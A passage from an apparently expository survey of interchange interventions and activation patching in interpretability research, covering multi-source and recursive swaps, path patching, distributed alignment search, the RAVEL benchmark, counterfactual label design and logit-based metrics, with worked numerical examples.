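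Activation patching and interchange interventions therefore perform the same operation, but their hypotheses differ in how much they predict. When both runs use real inputs and the researcher has derived the expected output in advance, as Wang and colleagues did for the position of the repeated name, the remaining differences are practical. Patching studies usually report an average shift in logits or probabilities over matched pairs of prompts, while interchange studies count matching outputs over a wider range of pairs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt can still lead to different interpretations. Some methods fall between the two, such as causal scrubbing, which uses a high-level model to choose the sources but makes no swaps in that model.

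Activation patching can also be used when there is no label for the output to match. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, offers both noising and denoising. A reward model gives each answer to a question a single score, and the library compares an answer people preferred with one they rejected. It reports the effect of a patch as a share of the original gap between the two scores, so a value of 1 means the patch removed the preference completely. An interchange test would need a high-level model that predicts what the score should be after the swap.

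Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which sweeps across many components to find those involved in a task, from confirmatory patching, which tests a specific hypothesis. Like probes and attribution scores, exploratory sweeps can narrow the candidate sites for an interchange test.

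## Equality networks and swaps from several sources (2023 onwards)

Most of the tests described so far replaced one value per run, even when the algorithm had several intermediate quantities. To test whether those quantities work together as they do in the algorithm, researchers can replace values at several sites at once, or insert a value from a run they have already altered. From 2023 they also swapped parts of a vector that don't correspond to any set of neurons, which greatly changed the results for trained networks.

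### A swap on the shapes task

Researchers call the shapes task hierarchical equality because the answer depends on a relation between two relations. Psychologists have long used it to test relational reasoning. As before, Y₁ and Y₂ record whether the shapes in the first and second pair match, and the output is true if Y₁ and Y₂ are equal.

*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the formal theory, illustrates the method with an example on this task. The base is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). Its first pair matches and its second doesn't, so the output is false. The source is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), where only the second pair matches, so the output is also false. If Y₂ takes its value from the source, both pairs in the base count as matching and the counterfactual label is true, even though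 each input gives false by itself. Replacing Y₁ instead also gives true, because both pairs then count as not matching.

To show a network that passes, they built one by hand. The pentagon is the vector (0.012, −0.301), the square is (−0.812, 0.456) and the triangle is (0.682, 0.333). In the first hidden layer, four neurons serve as the site for Y₁ and another four as the site for Y₂. Each site holds the differences between the two shape vectors in its pair, with separate neurons for positive and negative differences. The pair (square, pentagon), for example, gives 0, 0.757, 0.824 and 0, while two matching shapes give four zeros. With three shapes, a site can hold only seven different vectors, one representing "equal" and six representing "unequal".

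Let u be the sum of the four neurons for the first pair and v the sum for the second. The paper gives the network's logit for "true" as

|u − v| − (1 − ε)u − (1 − ε)v

where ε is a small positive number. The logit for "false" is always 0, and the network is supposed to answer true when the first logit is larger. But if only the second pair is unequal, u is 0 and the formula gives εv, which is positive, although the right answer is false. If both pairs match, it gives 0, and if neither does, it gives a negative number, although the right answer is true in both cases. The labels seem to be the wrong way round. If we read a positive value as false and anything else as true, the network is right on every input, and the swap comes out as it should. With ε = 0.1 the values are:

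| Run | u | v | Value of the formula | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 1.617 | 0.162 | False |
| Source | 1.581 | 0 | 0.158 | False |
| Base with the neurons for Y₂ from the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | True |
| Base with the neurons for Y₁ from the source | 1.581 | 1.617 | −2.842 | True |

The network has 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. A swap at one site needs a base and a source, which gives 81² = 6,561 combinations for each site. A swap at both sites, each with its own source, gives 81³ = 531,441. Geiger and colleagues provide code that checks them all.

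The example also shows how to simplify a network into an algorithm, which Geiger and colleagues break down into three operations. First, we drop the neurons that correspond to no variable, such as those in the second hidden layer. Then we treat each group of four neurons as a single variable. Finally, we merge its values, so that the six vectors for unequal pairs all become "unequal".

### Filling two sites at once

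A multi-source interchange replaces the values at several sites in the same run. The sites must not overlap, and each takes its value from its own source. For two variables V₁ and V₂ with sites L₁ and L₂, the hypothesis is now

N[L₁ ← s₁, L₂ ← s₂](b) = C[V₁ ← s₁, V₂ ← s₂](b) for all b, s₁ and s₂

This is a stronger claim than the two single-swap equalities together. Consider a network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, and which should output 1 only if both are 1. Its hidden units just copy the inputs, but its last step can also see the inputs themselves:

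h₁ = x₁

h₂ = x₂

output = (x₁ and x₂) if both hidden units differ from their inputs, otherwise (h₁ and h₂)

The hypothesis is that h₁ stores x₁, h₂ stores x₂, and the network combines the two. After a swap at h₁ alone, h₂ still matches its input, so the network uses h₁ and h₂ as the hypothesis predicts. The same holds for a swap at h₂ alone, and all 32 single swaps pass.

When the base is (1, 1) and the source for both sites is (0, 0), the hidden units are both set to 0, so the counterfactual label is 0. But both units now differ from their inputs, so the network uses the inputs instead and outputs 1. It also fails when the base is (0, 0) and the source for both sites is (1, 1). Of the 64 double swaps, 8 fail, so the IIA is 100 percent on single swaps and 87.5 percent on double swaps.

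Nobody would train a network to follow this rule, but real networks do keep spare copies of information, and their later computation can depend on whether a component has its normal value. For example, when Wang and colleagues disabled the usual heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads took over.

In the handcrafted equality network, double swaps give no information beyond what single swaps give. The two sites make up the whole first layer, and nothing else connects the input to the output, so the base no longer affects the output once both sites are replaced. The result is the same as using the source for Y₂ as the base and swapping only Y₁. The 6,561 single swaps at one site therefore determine the results of all 531,441 double swaps. Single swaps are not enough with three variables, because a single swap can't combine values from three different inputs. They are also not enough when something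 outside the sites still carries information from the base, as the other tokens in a transformer do.

The number of combinations grows quickly, since n inputs and k sources give n^(k+1) of them, so researchers usually have to sample.

### Values from a run that was already altered

In the 2021 tests on MQNLI, each node of the tree had its own experiment, and none showed that BERT passes the result at one node on to the next. A recursive interchange can test such a connection. The researcher alters one value in a run, records the resulting value at a later site, and inserts it into another run.

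Take an algorithm that adds four numbers in a chain:

S₁ = x + y

S₂ = S₁ + z

output = S₂ + w

Let the base be (0, 1, 1, 3), which adds up to 5. A plain swap with (1, 1, 2, 0) as the source sets S₂ to 4, so the output is 4 + 3 = 7. For a recursive interchange, we first run (1, 1, 2, 0) with S₁ set to 9, its value on a second source, (4, 5, 6, 7). In this altered run, S₂ is 9 + 2 = 11. We then set S₂ to 11 in the base run, and the output is 11 + 3 = 14.

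A network can pass every single swap without having the chain. Suppose it computes both sums directly from the input and corrects for any change to the first sum at the end:

h₁ = x + y

h₂ = x + y + z

output = h₂ + w + (h₁ − x − y)

The last term is zero unless someone intervenes on h₁. These are the outputs for the base above:

| Intervention on the base (0, 1, 1, 3) | Chain algorithm | Network without the chain |
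|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| S₁ from (4, 5, 6, 7) | 13 | 13 |
| S₂ from (1, 1, 2, 0) | 7 | 7 |
| Both, each from its own source | 7 | 15 |
| S₂ from a run on (1, 1, 2, 0) in which S₁ came from (4, 5, 6, 7) | 14 | 7 |

In the last row the network gives 7 because changing h₁ has no effect on h₂. The double swap also shows that the network doesn't match the chain, because in the chain S₁ has no influence on the output once S₂ is fixed. The recursive interchange is more specific, because it shows that the link from h₁ to h₂ is missing.

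Geiger and colleagues define recursive interchanges by depth. An ordinary interchange has depth 0, and one of depth m + 1 takes its values from runs with interventions of depth m. The example has depth 1. Greater depths would let a researcher follow a longer chain, but each added level multiplies the number of possible combinations.

### Path patching

Researchers had been using a special case of this before it had a general definition. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used on sentences with two names, measures the effect that one component has on the output through a particular later component. A plain swap at an attention head changes everything that depends on the head. A path patch changes only what the head (the sender) contributes to a chosen receiver:

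1. Run the source and record the sender's value.
2. Run the base with this value at the sender. Hold any components that should not pass the change on at their normal base values, and record the resulting value at the receiver.
3. Run the base again with nothing replaced except the receiver, which gets the value recorded in step 2.

In the final run the sender has its normal value again, so the source can affect the output only through the receiver. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes this as a recursive interchange whose outer and inner runs both use the base as input. If step 2 freezes other components, the inner intervention has two sources, because the sender's value comes from the source and the frozen values come from the base. Simpler experiments don't freeze these components, so the patch also includes indirect routes from sender to receiver.

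In the adding example, let the sender be the site for S₁ and the receiver the site for S₂. The base is the same as before, and the source is (4, 5, 6, 7). In the chain, S₁ becomes 9, so S₂ becomes 10 and the output becomes 13. In the network without the chain, h₂ stays at 2 and the output stays at 5. A plain swap at S₁ gave 13 for both networks.

Path patching becomes an interchange test when the high-level model also contains the sender and the receiver as variables. The researcher can then patch the same path in both models and compare their outputs.

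### A definition that requires every combination

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, include multi-source interchanges in their definition of what it means for an algorithm to describe a network. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes fit together, to unify the various definitions of causal abstraction. Their basic notion is a query, a type of question that can be put to either the algorithm or the network. An interchange query is a question about what the output would be on one input if certain variables took the values they have on other inputs.

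We can find the result of a swap by making it in the network and translating the output into the terms of the high-level model, or by translating the inputs first and making the swap in the high-level model. In an interchange abstraction, the two results agree for every choice of non-overlapping variables and all their sources. The conjunction network that passes all single swaps does not meet this standard.

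Lorenz and Tull point out that even this condition is weaker than constructive abstraction, which in their version applies to any value a site could hold, whereas interchanges only reach values that the network produces on some input. In the handcrafted equality network, suppose we set one of the neurons for the first pair to 0.05 and the other three to 0, which no combination of shapes produces. With ε = 0.1 and a matching second pair, the output is false, as if the first pair were unequal. If the second pair is a triangle and a square, the output is also false, as if the first pair were equal. The value 0.05 therefore can't be read consistently as "equal" or "unequal", even though the network passes every interchange.

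The earlier definition avoids this conflict. Geiger and colleagues give no meaning to vectors that no input produces, so the network still counts as an exact implementation. A related difficulty arises with recursive interchanges, which take values from altered runs, because an altered run can leave a later site with a vector that no ordinary input would produce. The interchange queries of Lorenz and Tull take all their values from unaltered runs, and passing these ordinary swaps doesn't guarantee that such a vector will have the right effect.

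### Swapping a direction instead of a neuron

So far every variable has had neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a small network to show how this assumption can hide an algorithm. The inputs are again 0 or 1, and the output should be true only if both are 1. With rounded weights, the network is

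h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = true if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, otherwise false

The network labels all four inputs correctly. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and we swap h₁ to test whether it stores x₁. The counterfactual label is true, but the network adds 0.60 from the source to 0.94 from the base, gets 1.54, and outputs false. Two of the 32 single swaps fail.

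The weights turn the point (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees around the origin, so each neuron mixes both inputs. If we turn (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. If we then swap one of these coordinates, turn the result by 20 degrees again, and let the network continue, all 32 swaps pass. In a larger layer, each rotated coordinate is likewise a weighted mixture of the neurons, and the site is a group of these coordinates, which together span a subspace. The swap changes the base's vector h(b) to h(b) + P(h(s) − h(b)), where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. Nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so Geiger and colleagues learn it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the rotation step by step to make the counterfactual labels more probable after the swaps, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

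Learning a rotation also replaces much of the search for a site. A layer of 32 neurons contains about 600 million sets of 16, and testing them all would take about 19 years at the speed Geiger and colleagues measured. Learning a rotation took them about 8 minutes. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of dimensions for each variable.

### What trained equality networks compute

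Geiger and colleagues trained three-layer networks on hierarchical equality, using random vectors as the objects. The networks were right on all the test examples, which contained vectors not seen in training. Their weights do not show whether they use the algorithm with Y₁ and Y₂, so Geiger and colleagues used swaps to investigate.

They compared that algorithm with two others that solve the task. One computes only the relation in the first pair and leaves the rest to the last step. The other has a single variable for the identity of the first object. Tests of the algorithm with both relations included single swaps and double swaps with two sources. The table gives the best IIA for each layer across several sizes of network and subspace. The last two columns are for whole neurons. The search tried blocks of neighbouring neurons, while the nearest whole-neuron alignment assigns neurons to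 variables to match the learned rotation as closely as possible.

| High-level variables | Subspace, layer 1 (%) | Subspace, layer 2 (%) | Subspace, layer 3 (%) | Best block of neurons, layer 1 (%) | Nearest whole-neuron alignment, layer 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 100 | 67 | 53 | 60 | 73 |
| Relation in the first pair | 99 | 65 | 50 | 64 | 60 |
| Identity of the first object | 52 | 55 | 52 | 50 | 46 |

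Geiger and colleagues balanced the two labels, so guessing gives about 50 percent, rather than the 5/9 that an inert site scores with three equally likely shapes. The algorithm would have looked like a poor description of the network if they had tested only whole neurons, but with subspaces it predicts the output after every swap in the first layer. By the third layer, almost no trace of the two separate relations can be found, presumably because the network has already combined them into an answer.

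The figure of 60 percent understates how well whole-neuron alignments can score, since the nearest one reached 73 percent at the same layer. The search also considered only neighbouring neurons, although the order of neurons in such a layer is arbitrary. DAS did not always score higher than whole neurons. For the relation in the first pair, a block of neurons in layer 3 scored 57 percent and the best subspace DAS found scored only 50, although a rotation could in principle have picked out the same neurons.

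In the networks with 16 neurons per layer, one direction per relation gave an IIA of 88 percent, and two gave 97 percent. The perfect score came from subspaces with eight dimensions each. Together the two subspaces fill the layer, so a double swap replaces everything from the base, as in the handcrafted network, and any error in it would also show up in a single swap. Smaller subspaces are a harder test because the remaining dimensions still carry information from the base.

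A subspace that appears to encode "the first pair is equal" might only store the two objects, which later layers could then compare. To check this, Geiger and colleagues kept the learned subspace and trained another rotation inside it to look for a part that stores the identity of the first object. The IIA was about 51 percent. They conclude that the network represents equality abstractly and implements the symbolic algorithm.

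The swaps support this conclusion well for the two relations. The evidence that the relation has no parts is weaker, because it comes from a failed search that covered only subspaces with half the dimensions of the original. But the direct search for the first object's identity in the whole layer also ended close to 50 percent, which makes it less likely that the researchers missed it.

Geiger and colleagues also trained rotations on networks with random weights that could not do the task. This didn't raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 numbers in the input, because a large enough random network has some directions that happen to produce the right outputs. They take this as evidence that DAS cannot create new behaviour, but researchers later disputed whether the network itself relies on the subspaces that DAS learns.

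### BERT and "not" again

The same paper returns to MoNLI, the dataset about general and specific nouns with and without "not". In 2020, the largest subset on which every swap agreed with the INFER algorithm had 98 of the 2,678 examples. Geiger and colleagues suggested at the time that the relation between the nouns might occupy only part of a vector.

They now fine-tuned a BERT that labelled all its MoNLI training and test examples correctly, and looked for subspaces in the vector above the summary token at the start of the input. The high-level model is INFER with a second variable that records whether the sentences contain "not". This is the best IIA across the three subspace sizes they tried, along with the nearest whole-neuron alignment in layer 9:

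| High-level variables | Subspace, layer 7 (%) | Subspace, layer 9 (%) | Subspace, layer 11 (%) | Whole neurons, layer 9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and the relation between the nouns | 67 | 100 | 92 | 51 |
| Relation between the nouns | 91 | 100 | 100 | 47 |
| Identity of one noun | 89 | 96 | 93 | 50 |

The paper also reports a search over blocks of neurons for BERT, but its nine scores are identical to those for the equality networks. This looks like a copying error, so only the last column can be used for the comparison with whole neurons.

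In layer 9, 256 dimensions behave like the relation between the nouns and another 256 behave like negation. Swapping both variables still leaves a third of the 768 dimensions from the base, so it tests more than replacing a whole layer does. In layer 7, swaps of the relation mostly work, but the combined model does much worse. Perhaps the summary token has information about the nouns by layer 7 but not yet a usable value for negation.

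The result also rules out the possibility, left open by the 2020 subsets, that the site stores the final answer. Such a site could not score close to 100 percent on a mixture of sentences with and without "not".

The rotation can't be credited with the whole improvement since 2020, because the token, the layer and BERT's earlier training also differ, and the new BERT makes no mistakes that could spoil a swap. Comparison with the whole-neuron scores at the same site is better evidence that the rotation matters. But all the subspace scores come from the examples used to train the rotations, and each is the best of three attempts. This is a minor concern for the equality networks, which had 640,000 training examples for a rotation of at most 32 dimensions. The concern is greater for BERT, which had at most 24,000 examples for a rotation of 768 dimensions, with nearly 295,000 adjustable angles.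 Scoring new sentence pairs would better test whether the subspace holds the relation in general.

Geiger and colleagues again searched inside the subspace, this time for the identity of a single noun. Unlike the search in the equality network, this one succeeded, with an IIA of 97 to 98 percent. They conclude that the subspace that seemed to encode the relation "pug entails dog" instead stores the two words, and that later layers work out the relation from them.

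The way they built the test examples makes this less certain. A random noun usually has no clear relation to the base's premise noun ("car" and "tree", for instance), so they chose a replacement that is more general or more specific than that noun. They then seem to have used another sentence pair containing these same two nouns as the source. If so, the source always has the same relation that the swap is meant to create in the base, and a subspace that held only the relation would also pass the test for word identity. Separating word identity from the relation would require a source in which the new noun has the opposite relation to its partner. For example, if the base's premise noun is "dog" and the new hypothesis noun is "husky", the source could pair "husky" with a still more specific term. Swapping the identity of "husky" would then give a different label from swapping the relation.

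## Choosing input pairs and counterfactual labels (2022 to 2026)

The MoNLI test for word identity may have been inconclusive because of how the researchers chose their sources. Running every ordered pair in a varied sample, as researchers did in 2020 and 2021, makes such problems less likely. But researchers who train subspaces or test large language models usually construct a limited set of pairs, so their conclusions depend on which explanations those pairs can distinguish.

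### Four accounts of one site

Take the adding network again, with (1, 2, 3) as the base. The hypothesis is that the site holds x + y. It might instead hold only x, or hold the whole answer, or be inert. Each account implies an output after the swap:

| Source | Holds x + y | Holds x | Inert | Holds the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| (4, 2, 6) | 9 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
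| (2, 1, 9) | 6 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 3) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 12 |

With (4, 5, 6) as the source, all four outputs differ. With (4, 2, 6), the second digit is the same as in the base, so a site that holds only x passes the test. The last two sources are the earlier examples in which an inert site and a site holding the whole answer passed. A pair therefore tests a hypothesis only against rival hypotheses that predict a different output for that pair.

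For any base (x, y, z) and source (x′, y′, z′), a site that holds x gives x′ + y + z, which matches the label only if y′ = y. About 76 percent of random pairs avoid both this coincidence and the two that let an inert site or a whole-answer site pass. Random pairs are less useful when the task has only two possible answers, because rival hypotheses then predict the same answer much more often. On the shapes task, for example, an inert site passes 56 percent of swaps.

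Even (4, 5, 6) separates only the rivals in the table. If the site held y + z, the output would be 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12, and x + z gives 12 as well. This is because each digit of the source is exactly three higher than the base's, so exchanging any two of them adds six. The source (4, 7, 9) is better. Its digits are higher by 3, 5 and 6, and every choice of digits gives a different output:

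| Digits whose sum the site holds | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|
| None (inert) | 6 |
| x | 9 |
| y | 11 |
| z | 12 |
| x and y | 14 |
| x and z | 15 |
| y and z | 17 |
| All three | 20 |

Researchers can also compare patterns of output changes across many pairs. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) record how swapping each high-level variable changes the algorithm's output on a set of pairs, and how swapping each candidate site changes the network's output. They then match variables to sites with similar patterns. In the table of four accounts, the pattern for x + y is +6, +3, 0, +6, and the pattern for x is +3, +3, +1, +3. If two variables had the same pattern on the chosen pairs, this method could not distinguish them either. Chang and colleagues note that a high IIA supports a match only on the evaluated pairs.

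### Three ways to find a word in a list

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used this kind of design to study how language models look up a word in a list of statements. One of their pairs is:

| | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First clause | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second clause | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third clause | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
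| Fourth clause | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

The site is the vector at the last token, which earlier studies suggested holds the position of the relevant clause. If it does, the model should answer "jam" after the swap, because the source's question is about the second clause and "jam" is in the base's second clause. If the site holds the name in the question, the model should look up Ann in the base and answer "ale". If it holds a pointer to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie". If it has no effect on the answer, the model should still answer "tea".

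In lists of 20 clauses, Gemma-2-2B-it, a small language model, followed position almost exclusively when the position was at the start or end of the list. In the middle, position explained only about 20 percent of the answers. The name and the pointer explained many of the others, in proportions that depended on which word of the clause the question asked for. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. Two of the earlier studies had concluded that position was enough, but their lists had only two or three clauses and so hardly any middle. Li and colleagues later found the same difference between the middle and the ends with their buckets.

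Gur-Arieh and colleagues also made pairs in which position agreed with the name or with the pointer. The model then consistently gave the word that both indicated, even in the middle of the list. If they had used only such pairs, the position hypothesis would have scored well throughout the list, with the same model and list length.

They point out another weakness of the first pair. "Pie" is also the source's own answer, so swapping a site that holds the finished answer would produce "pie" too. They made a second dataset in which the source's answer, such as "cod", doesn't occur in the base. Swapping in a finished answer would then make the model say "cod", but swapping in a pointer would not, because the base has no "cod" to point to. The swap did not produce "cod" in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, but it did one layer later. The earlier layer therefore holds a pointer,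 and the later result rules out that the model refuses to name words missing from its list.

They combined the three mechanisms into one high-level model that predicts a probability for each clause. Its predictions scored about 0.95 for similarity to the language model's, where 1 means identical probabilities. Using position alone, with all the probability on a single clause, scored 0.44, which is lower than giving every clause the same probability (0.50). When position could also favour neighbouring clauses, it scored between 0.69 and 0.84, still without the name or the pointer. Part of the old hypothesis's failure therefore came from treating position as exact.

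### Making the labels

The counterfactual label is the high-level model's output after the swap. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that IIA uses only this output, not the algorithm that produced it. They therefore let the researcher state the expected output directly, as a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them.

Suppose a multiple-choice question labels its four options X, C, P and A, and the second option is correct, so the answer is C. In the source question, the options are K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. If the site holds the position of the correct option, the model should answer A after the swap. If it holds the letter, the model should answer D. If the site has no effect on the answer, the model should still answer C. If both questions used the same letters in the same order, position and letter would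 predict the same answer.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), another study of multiple-choice questions, uses two kinds of altered prompt for this reason, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content. The multiple-choice tasks in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also include prompts with different symbols or a different order of options.

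Errors in the high-level model lead to wrong labels. Suppose a bug in the adding algorithm makes it keep only the last digit of S₁. With (7, 8, 6) as the source, S₁ becomes 5 instead of 15, and the label for the base (1, 2, 3) is 8 instead of 18. Two digits add up to ten or more in 45 percent of cases, so a site that holds x + y perfectly would have an IIA of only 55 percent. Researchers can catch such errors by running the algorithm without a swap and comparing its outputs with the correct answers. INFER, for example, would fail that check on sentences with two negations.

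The check can't show which of two correct algorithms the network uses, because they can differ only in their labels after a swap. The two equivalent formulas in Li and colleagues' logic task are an example.

### Variables that change together

Labels can also fail to separate two variables when their values are related. In column addition, the digit written in the units column gives partial information about the carry. A 9 there always means nothing was carried, since two digits add up to at most 18. A site that holds the digit could therefore pass some tests for the carry.

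*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes pairs of four-digit problems that exclude this explanation. The two problems have different carries into the tens or hundreds column, but the same preceding output digit. The swap also doesn't change the carry out of that column, so only one digit of the answer should change. A two-digit example is the base 27 + 48 = 75 and the source 12 + 33 = 45. Both answers end in 5, but only the base carries a 1 into the tens column. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the base's answer to 65.

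Using these pairs, the researchers searched for a subspace that holds the carry. On new problems, swapping the best subspace they found produced the exact counterfactual answer 1.6 percent of the time in a model after supervised fine-tuning, and 12.5 percent of the time in a later version. Swapping a site that has no effect would score 0, because the counterfactual answer always differs from the original. The scores were about as low on the problems used to select the subspace (3.1 and 9.4 percent), so poor generalisation alone doesn't explain the failure. These models may not store the carry in one place, or the search may have missed it.

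### Lining up prompts of different lengths

A swap needs corresponding sites in both runs. If one prompt has an extra word, token position 7 may be a noun in one run and a verb in the other, so a failed swap is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. MQNLI uses padding tokens to keep the positions aligned. In their experiment on cities, Li and colleagues used the same template for base and source and changed only the city.

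Names can still take up different numbers of tokens, so researchers often define the site by its role in the sentence, such as the last token of the city's name. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares prompts of different lengths and instead defines the sites by their position in the model's response. The labels don't require inputs of equal length. In the multiple-choice example, "fourth option" means the same thing in both questions even if one is twice as long.

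### When the network gives a wrong answer

Suppose the adding network, given the source (4, 5, 6), adds 4 and 5 to get 8, and so outputs 14 instead of 15. If we swap this partial sum into the base (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 11, while the label is 12. The swap counts as a failure even though the site holds the network's own sum of the first two digits, as the hypothesis says. An error on the base can also make a swap fail.

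Researchers therefore often keep only pairs for which the network answers both the base and the source correctly. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this with questions about left and right, where the source is a mirror image of the base.

Filtering can remove most pairs. If a network is right on 60 percent of inputs and its errors are independent, it is right on both inputs in only 36 percent of random pairs. Filtering can also favour the hypothesis. For example, a network that uses the algorithm on 60 percent of inputs and guesses among three labels on the rest is right on about 73 percent of inputs. It used the algorithm on 82 percent of those. The effect is small for networks that rarely err, such as the GPT-2 in Li and colleagues' logic task, which was right 99.7 percent of the time.

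Muratore and Mathis avoid the filter by taking labels from the network's own answers. If a model wrongly chooses the second option on the source, they expect the swap to move its answer to the second option in the base. They report that, on science questions, a subspace trained this way followed the model's answers, including the wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers. This method is suited to studying where a model stores its choice, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at that choice, because the researcher never specifies an algorithm for finding the right option. Some tasks still require the researcher to specify an algorithm. For example, to list the possible answers for a carry, the researcher has to work out the sum with and without it.

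### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

If we swap the vector for "Tokyo" into a sentence about Paris and the model then places Paris in Asia, the vector may hold the continent. It may also hold everything the model knows about Tokyo. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark to separate these possibilities. It runs the same swap on questions about other attributes, whose answers should stay the same:

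| What the site holds | "Paris is in the continent of" | "People in Paris speak" |
|---|---|---|
| The continent | Asia | French |
| Everything about the city | Asia | Japanese |
| Nothing the model uses (inert) | Europe | French |

The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. For a base about entity E and a source about entity E′, the label is the attribute of E′ if the question is about the target attribute, and otherwise that of E. The source doesn't have to ask a question at all. It can be a sentence from Wikipedia that merely mentions the entity. The benchmark reports three scores:

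- Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value.
- Iso (for isolation) is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes.
- Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso.

For their experiments on Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues kept the entities and question templates on which the model was most accurate. This reduced the 3,552 cities to 800 and the 150 city templates to 90. The model's average accuracy on the remaining data was between 94 and 97 percent, depending on the type of entity. The results therefore concern cities that the model usually answers questions about correctly. Huang and colleagues tested each method on entities left out of its training data and, separately, on new templates.

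DAS, the method that learns a rotation, trains only for Cause. Huang and colleagues also introduced a multi-task version, MDAS, which trains for Iso as well. These are their results on new cities and verbs:

| Entities and method | Cause (%) | Iso (%) | Disentangle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| Cities, MDAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |
| Verbs, DAS | 52.3 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
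| Verbs, MDAS | 8.8 | 90.2 | 49.5 |

For cities, MDAS has somewhat less control over the target attribute but disturbs the others much less. Across all five entity types, it had the best Disentangle score of the eight methods, with 60.1 percent on new entities and 65.6 percent on new templates. DAS scored 56.5 and 57.3 percent.

Like IIA, these figures need a baseline. Swapping a site that has no effect on the output gives a Cause score near 0 and an Iso score equal to the model's accuracy, so the Disentangle score is about 48 percent, or slightly more if base and source sometimes share a value. Replacing the whole vector scored 40.5 percent on new entities. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits activations into many components, scored 48.6 percent. On verbs, MDAS scored barely above the no-effect baseline, and its low Cause score shows that its swaps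 seldom changed the target attribute. DAS had nearly the same Disentangle score on verbs but changed the target attribute about half the time, so the average alone doesn't show how the two methods differ.

Huang and colleagues found some attributes hard to separate with every supervised method they tried, in particular country from language and latitude from longitude, but language and continent could be separated. When they swapped the continent subspace that DAS had learned, the time zone also changed in 62 percent of cases. The form of the labels may partly explain this, because time zone answers are often strings like "Asia/Shanghai", which begin with the name of a continent.

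A low Iso score also has two possible explanations. The site may hold other attributes besides the target, or the language model may work out those attributes from the target. Suppose the target is the country, and a swap changes it from France to Japan. The benchmark's label for the continent is still Europe. If the language model works out the continent from the country, swapping a site that holds only the country will change the continent to Asia, which the benchmark counts as a failure of isolation. The labels amount to a high-level model in which no attribute depends on another. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable in the language model, and describe such side effects as seemingly unavoidable. A high-level model with an arrow from country to continent would predict Asia, and could be used to test whether the side effect is part of the language model's computation.

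A method can have a high Iso score but give poor control over the target attribute. For the language of a city, MDAS had an Iso score of 90.3 percent on new templates but a Cause score of 20.0 percent. Li and colleagues also used MDAS to find their language subspace in Llama-3.1-8B, which was weak even though they had sampled training pairs about language five times as often as pairs about the other attributes. They conclude that MDAS isolated the language only by collapsing its representation into a few coarse groups.

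## Counting correct labels or measuring shifts in logits (2022 to 2026)

IIA measures how often the network outputs the counterfactual label after a swap. Most activation patching studies instead measure how far the swap moved the network's output towards that label, and they don't all measure the shift the same way.

### Logits, probabilities and whole distributions

Let t be the counterfactual label and o the network's original answer on the base. The logit difference is

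D = logit(t) − logit(o)

and the effect of a swap is the change in D. A researcher can instead measure the change in the label's probability, which depends on the logits of all the tokens w in the vocabulary:

P(t) = e^logit(t) / Σ e^logit(w)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two complete distributions. If R(w) is the probability of token w in a reference run and Q(w) its probability after the swap, then

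KL(R ‖ Q) = Σ R(w) · ln( R(w) / Q(w) )

This is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as Q moves away from R.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) generally recommends the logit difference, because anything that raises both answers' logits equally cancels out. Heimersheim and Nanda add that it suits transformers, whose final vector is a sum of contributions. A component that lowers the logit of any repeated name by 1 therefore always adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the other name. Its effect on the probability depends on the starting point, and they note that raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

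To compare effects across prompts and models, researchers often rescale them:

recovery = (patched − base) / (source − base)

Each term is the value of the chosen measure in that run. Recovery is 0 if the swap leaves the measure unchanged and 1 if it moves the measure to its value in the source run.

### Two sites with nearly equal recovery

Suppose we test two sites on the same four pairs. Before the swap, the counterfactual label's logit minus the original answer's logit is −4 in every pair, and a full effect would change this difference to +4. Swapping site A changes it to −0.5 in every pair. Swapping site B changes it to +0.5 in three pairs and leaves it at −4 in the fourth.

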